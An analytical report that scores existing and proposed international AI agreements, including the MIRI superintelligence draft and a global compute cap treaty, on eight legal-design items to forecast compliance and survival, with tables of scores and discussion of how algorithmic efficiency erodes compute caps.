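On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (Shanghai government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include China, Russia, Brazil and Serbia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai.

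Those facts narrow the possible scores for two items. An agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so legal form should get at least 1. The standing body should also get at least 1, or 2 if the organisation has its own permanent staff. The other items depend on the articles of the agreement. Even with those two minimums, the survival total could be anywhere from 2 to 12, which is too wide a range to use, so all eight items stay unscored.

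The new organisation's voting rule would help a forecaster guess whether members have an express right to leave, because Daßler and colleagues found exit clauses less often in organisations that decide by unanimity. The date the agreement takes effect also matters. The Shanghai government says the 29 countries became founding members by signing, but agreements of this kind usually need ratification before the organisation legally exists.

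An organisation's chance of surviving to 2036 is a poor guide to whether its members will follow rules on AI, and vice versa. The International Atomic Energy Agency has operated for nearly seventy years, but North Korea, whose sites it once inspected, still built nuclear weapons.

There is some reason to expect the new organisation to last. It already has the kind of varied membership that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni linked to survival, and China has an interest in keeping an organisation that it hosts. But the members have not yet shown that they will fund it.

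None of this helps to predict what members will do with AI. Founding agreements mostly impose administrative duties, such as paying dues and taking part in meetings. If this one contains no limits on AI, a member could keep every promise in it while developing any model it liked. The compliance score would then measure how well the text supports those duties. If the organisation later adopts rules on conduct, a forecaster should score them as a separate accord, based on their own legal form, precision and monitoring. The organisation's staff would count in favour of those rules only if they helped carry them out.

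### How far two scorers could differ

The convention's compliance score could be anywhere from 3 to 8, and the Paris Call's from 1 to 4. A scorer would reach these extremes only by reading every disputed item strictly or every one generously, and most people would be strict on some items and generous on others. Five of the convention's compliance items are disputed, each between two neighbouring scores. If two scorers chose at random on all five, their totals would differ by about 1.2 points on average.

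The ranges overlap, so the Paris Call could tie with the convention or beat it, but with random choices on every disputed item this would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The convention also stays ahead if monitoring and penalties count double, with 6 out of 16 to the Paris Call's 4. A forecaster can be fairly confident that the convention is better designed for compliance. But its parties won't necessarily do more about frontier AI, because the convention leaves out much of the activity that the Paris Call covers.

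The convention also has the same compliance score as the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. The weapons treaty had no monitoring, and states had a strong incentive to cheat in secret. The comparison is less worrying for the AI convention because a government gains much less by secretly neglecting AI rules that protect its own citizens.

Disagreement between scorers hardly changes the survival forecast. The convention's score could range from 4 to 8. If similar treaties typically score 6 and 20 percent of them end within ten years, the forecast chance of the convention ending in that time would be between 18 and 22 percent. Getting the base rate right would matter far more than settling the disputed items.

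In the table, brackets show the range that careful scorers could defend, and a dash marks an item left unscored.

| Item | Council of Europe convention (if in force) | Paris Call | White House Accord | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 1 (1–2) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Precision | 1 (0–1) | 1 (0–1) | – | – |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 (0–1) | – | – |
| Disputes and penalties | 0 (0–1) | 0 | – | – |
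| Standing body | 1 (1–2) | 0 (0–1) | – | – |
| Escape clause | 1 (0–1) | 1 | – | – |
| Term and revision | 1 | 1 (1–2) | – | – |
| Withdrawal terms | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| **Compliance score** | **5 of 12 (3–8)** | **3 of 12 (1–4)** | **No total** | **No total** |
| **Survival score** | **5 of 12 (4–8)** | **2 of 12 (2–4)** | **No total** | **No total** |

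## Scoring proposed AI treaties

Researchers have drafted AI treaties that go much further than anything governments have signed. Two are complete enough to score on all eight items. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose halting progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Miotti and Wasil (2023) wrote a shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Both drafts would ban new models that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train.

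The scores assume that each draft enters into force unchanged. The forecast period is again ten years.

### The MIRI draft

The ban on large training runs is binding and firm, so legal form gets 2. Precision also gets 2 because, besides the main cap, the draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations and requires a report on any run above 10^22. Governments must hold companies to the same limits. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's research ban covers training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". This is vaguer, so a forecasting question about the research ban would get only 1 for precision.

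The treaty scores 2 on monitoring. Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. An American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval at the site before any run above 10^22 operations starts. Inspectors can also visit suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country.

Each of those visits needs consensus approval from an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own secret site. A forecaster asked about hidden training could therefore reasonably give monitoring a score of 1.

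The draft scores 1 on disputes and penalties because of the same veto. The council can find a breach, make a country give up AI hardware and call for sanctions, but it cannot act against the United States or China without the accused government's agreement. For any other country, the draft scores 2 on this item, which raises both totals by a point. The draft also lets a party sabotage or even bomb a superintelligence project as a last resort, without a prior vote. This provision doesn't raise the score to 2 because a single state would decide, and the threat is hard to believe against a nuclear power.

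The draft scores 2 for its standing body, a permanent technical organisation with its own director-general. It scores 1 on escape clauses because it has none. It scores 2 on term and revision because it has no end date and the technical organisation can change the limits without new ratifications.

The withdrawal terms also score 2. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, the other parties may still act against it. A strict scorer might give 1, because the departing state's duties apply only during the notice year.

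### The compute cap treaty

Miotti and Wasil's draft matches MIRI's on legal form and precision but leaves many institutions and procedures to later negotiations. Governments would report where their large concentrations of AI hardware are, but the treaty would only oblige them to negotiate the creation of an agency to verify the reports. Monitoring gets 1 because the parties would review the treaty's operation every year, though 0 is defensible until someone can check the reports. Parties would be tempted to exceed a training cap and could hide it, so the lack of verification should lower a compliance forecast by more than one point on this score suggests.

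Parties would settle disputes by negotiation, which scores 0, though a generous scorer might give 1 because governments must report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The yearly conference scores 1 as a standing body. It also reviews the cap, but the text has no voting rule for changing the cap, so term and revision scores 1. Withdrawal requires six months' notice and scores 1.

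| Item | MIRI draft | Compute cap treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 2 (1–2) | 1 (0–1) |
| Disputes and penalties | 1 | 0 (0–1) |
| Standing body | 2 | 1 |
| Escape clause | 1 | 1 |
| Term and revision | 2 | 1 (1–2) |
| Withdrawal terms | 2 (1–2) | 1 |
| **Compliance score** | **10 of 12 (9–10)** | **7 of 12 (6–8)** |
| **Survival score** | **10 of 12 (9–10)** | **6 of 12 (6–8)** |

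The MIRI draft scores higher than any of the four trial cases did when they took effect. But the compute cap treaty is deeper in one respect, because it bans possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them, while the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively. Under the compute cap treaty, governments would have to stop people from using both models, and they have no practical way to find every copy.

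The compute cap treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two countries had ratified it. A forecasting question on whether it enters into force could therefore resolve "yes" even if neither the United States nor China had ratified it.

### How fast a compute cap loosens

A cap of 10^24 operations is exact, but developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a given level of ability takes about a sixth as many operations one year later. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold.

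The cap also starts closer to the frontier than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Those models therefore used less than 100 times the cap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 100 times the cap, without exceeding the cap, in about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6). At threefold a year, it would take about 4.2 years. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, it would take under two years at the sixfold rate.

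The next table assumes the sixfold rate. Its last column shows how long 16 H100s, running at half their rated speed, would need to train a model as capable as the best one the cap allowed at signing.

| Years after signing | What a run at the cap is worth in signing-day operations | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 8 months |
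| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1 week |

The monitoring rules in the MIRI draft go out of date along with its cap. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. That is safe enough at first, because nobody would wait four years for one training run. After two years, the same cluster could complete that run in six weeks. After three, the run would need fewer than 10^22 operations, and the developer would not have to report it.

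The sixfold rate may be too high for a world with a treaty. Ho and co-authors measured it while companies were free to pursue better methods and had huge numbers of chips for experiments, and the MIRI draft would restrict both. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, the cap would take about 11 years to loosen a hundredfold. But a ban would be hard to enforce on the small-scale research behind many advances. Progress may also be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, though these reflect what models can do, not efficiency alone.

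The parties would have to lower the cap by about 14 percent every month to offset a sixfold yearly gain. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A deadlock therefore restores the looser cap. Negotiators could instead have the cap fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agree to stop it. This would not raise the draft's survival score, which already includes full marks for revision, but it could matter more than several items that do earn points.

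### What twelve months' notice allows

A state that has given notice of withdrawal remains bound by the cap until the notice period ends. At the sixfold annual rate, a run at the cap on the last day of a 12-month notice period is equivalent to six such runs on the first day. With a six-month notice period, it is equivalent to about 2.4.

Once a state has left the treaty, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days with 100,000 H100s running at half speed. A year's notice therefore does little to protect the other parties if the leaving state keeps its chips, which is why the MIRI draft requires it to give them up first. But a government that is leaving because it believes its supreme interests are in danger may well refuse, and so break the treaty instead of withdrawing lawfully, much as Russia and Ukraine suspended treaties that gave them no right to do so.

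Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has just bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the treaty's limits by then to stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

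Finke also recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. With his term and notice period, the MIRI draft's survival score would fall from 10 to 8. It would be 7 if the scorer expected the talks to fail, because the treaty would then end within the ten years. Finke accepts these weaker terms partly because he thinks governments prefer agreements they can leave.

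### Adoption and survival

Some of the terms that raise the MIRI draft's score also give states reasons not to sign it. For instance, a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run even if it was thousands of times smaller than a frontier run. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

Recent diplomacy supports them. A summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026 produced no binding agreement on AI, only a plan to continue a dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The same month, a White House official said Washington would press G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Both drafts depend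 on such a body. Under an earlier plan, *Taking control* (2023), most of the major AI powers would have signed a moratorium treaty within 12 months of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but they did not.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the chances of adoption and survival separately. The adoption chances in the example below are invented. The survival chances assume, as before, that similar treaties typically score 6 and that 20 percent of them end within ten years.

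| | Strict treaty | Looser treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Survival score | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of entering into force by 2030 | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of then lasting ten years | 84% | 80% |
| Chance of both | 1.7% | 8% |

Once in force, the strict treaty is slightly more likely to last, but the looser one is almost five times as likely to enter into force and last ten years. The strict treaty would need a 9.5 percent chance of adoption to match that. The looser treaty still may not be more useful, because its parties may be less likely to keep to the limits. If they had a 20 percent chance of doing so and the strict treaty's parties had a 90 percent chance, each treaty would have roughly a 1.5 percent chance of entering into force, lasting ten years and working.

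The estimates of whether a treaty will be signed and whether it will survive are also linked. If the United States and China ever signed something like the MIRI draft, an AI disaster or a near miss would probably have changed their minds first. The survival estimate should therefore assume governments more alarmed than today's, while allowing for the alarm to fade. Negotiators would probably also change the text. Negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention before anyone signed the treaty. If the MIRI draft lost its inspections too, a forecaster would have to score it again.

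MIRI suggests a gradual route, which gives forecasters nearer-term events to predict. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The talks on incident notification could be an early step, but they are a long way from a cap.

### The Manchester Compact and the UN call

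Two proposals from November 2026 have no text yet. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

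Neither announcement settles the legal form, penalties or exit terms. The ranges below assume that each proposal becomes a non-binding accord containing what its sponsor announced and little else.

| Item | Manchester Compact | UN framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Monitoring | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Disputes and penalties | 0 | 0 |
| Standing body | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Escape clause | 1 | 1 |
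| Term and revision | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Withdrawal terms | 0 | 0 |
| **Compliance score** | **2–6** | **3–7** |
| **Survival score** | **2–4** | **3–5** |

Both proposals score at least 1 for monitoring because their sponsors want independent checks. The UN framework also scores at least 1 for a standing body, since someone has to carry out the oversight. If either proposal became a treaty, it would gain 1 or 2 points for legal form and at least 1 for withdrawal. The G20 is less likely to produce a treaty because its leaders usually issue declarations.

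The two proposals have similar deadlines. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) dates the Manchester summit to November 2027, and Guterres's year ends on 23 November. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable as obstacles to the compact. Independent checks are the aim most vulnerable to American objections, and without them the compact's compliance score could be as low as 1. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, and neither signed the Paris Call on AI in November 2026, so even a low-scoring compact would matter if both endorsed it.

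### Which changes would move the scores most

| Proposal | Change | Compliance | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The accused government loses its vote on inspections and breaches | 10 → 11 | 10 → 11 |
| MIRI draft | Finke's term and notice period replace the present ones | No change | 10 → 8 |
| Compute cap treaty | The treaty itself creates an agency that inspects sites and adjusts the cap | 7 → 9 | 6 → 8 |
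| Manchester Compact, weakest version | It becomes a binding treaty with a firm main duty | 2 → 4 | 2 → 5 |
| Manchester Compact, weakest version | It defines an AI incident and sets a deadline for reporting one | 2 → 4 | No change |
| UN framework, weakest version | It becomes a binding treaty with a firm main duty | 3 → 5 | 3 → 6 |

Removing the accused government's vote would also secure the MIRI draft's second point for monitoring, which is doubtful while the United States and China can block inspections of their own sites. Those two governments would probably resist this change more than any other.

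If compliance is measured by whether governments and developers report on time, an exact rule on reporting incidents would raise the Manchester Compact's compliance score as much as making the compact binding. Most governments could adopt the rule without ratifying anything, and it would require much less of the United States and China than a limit on training would.
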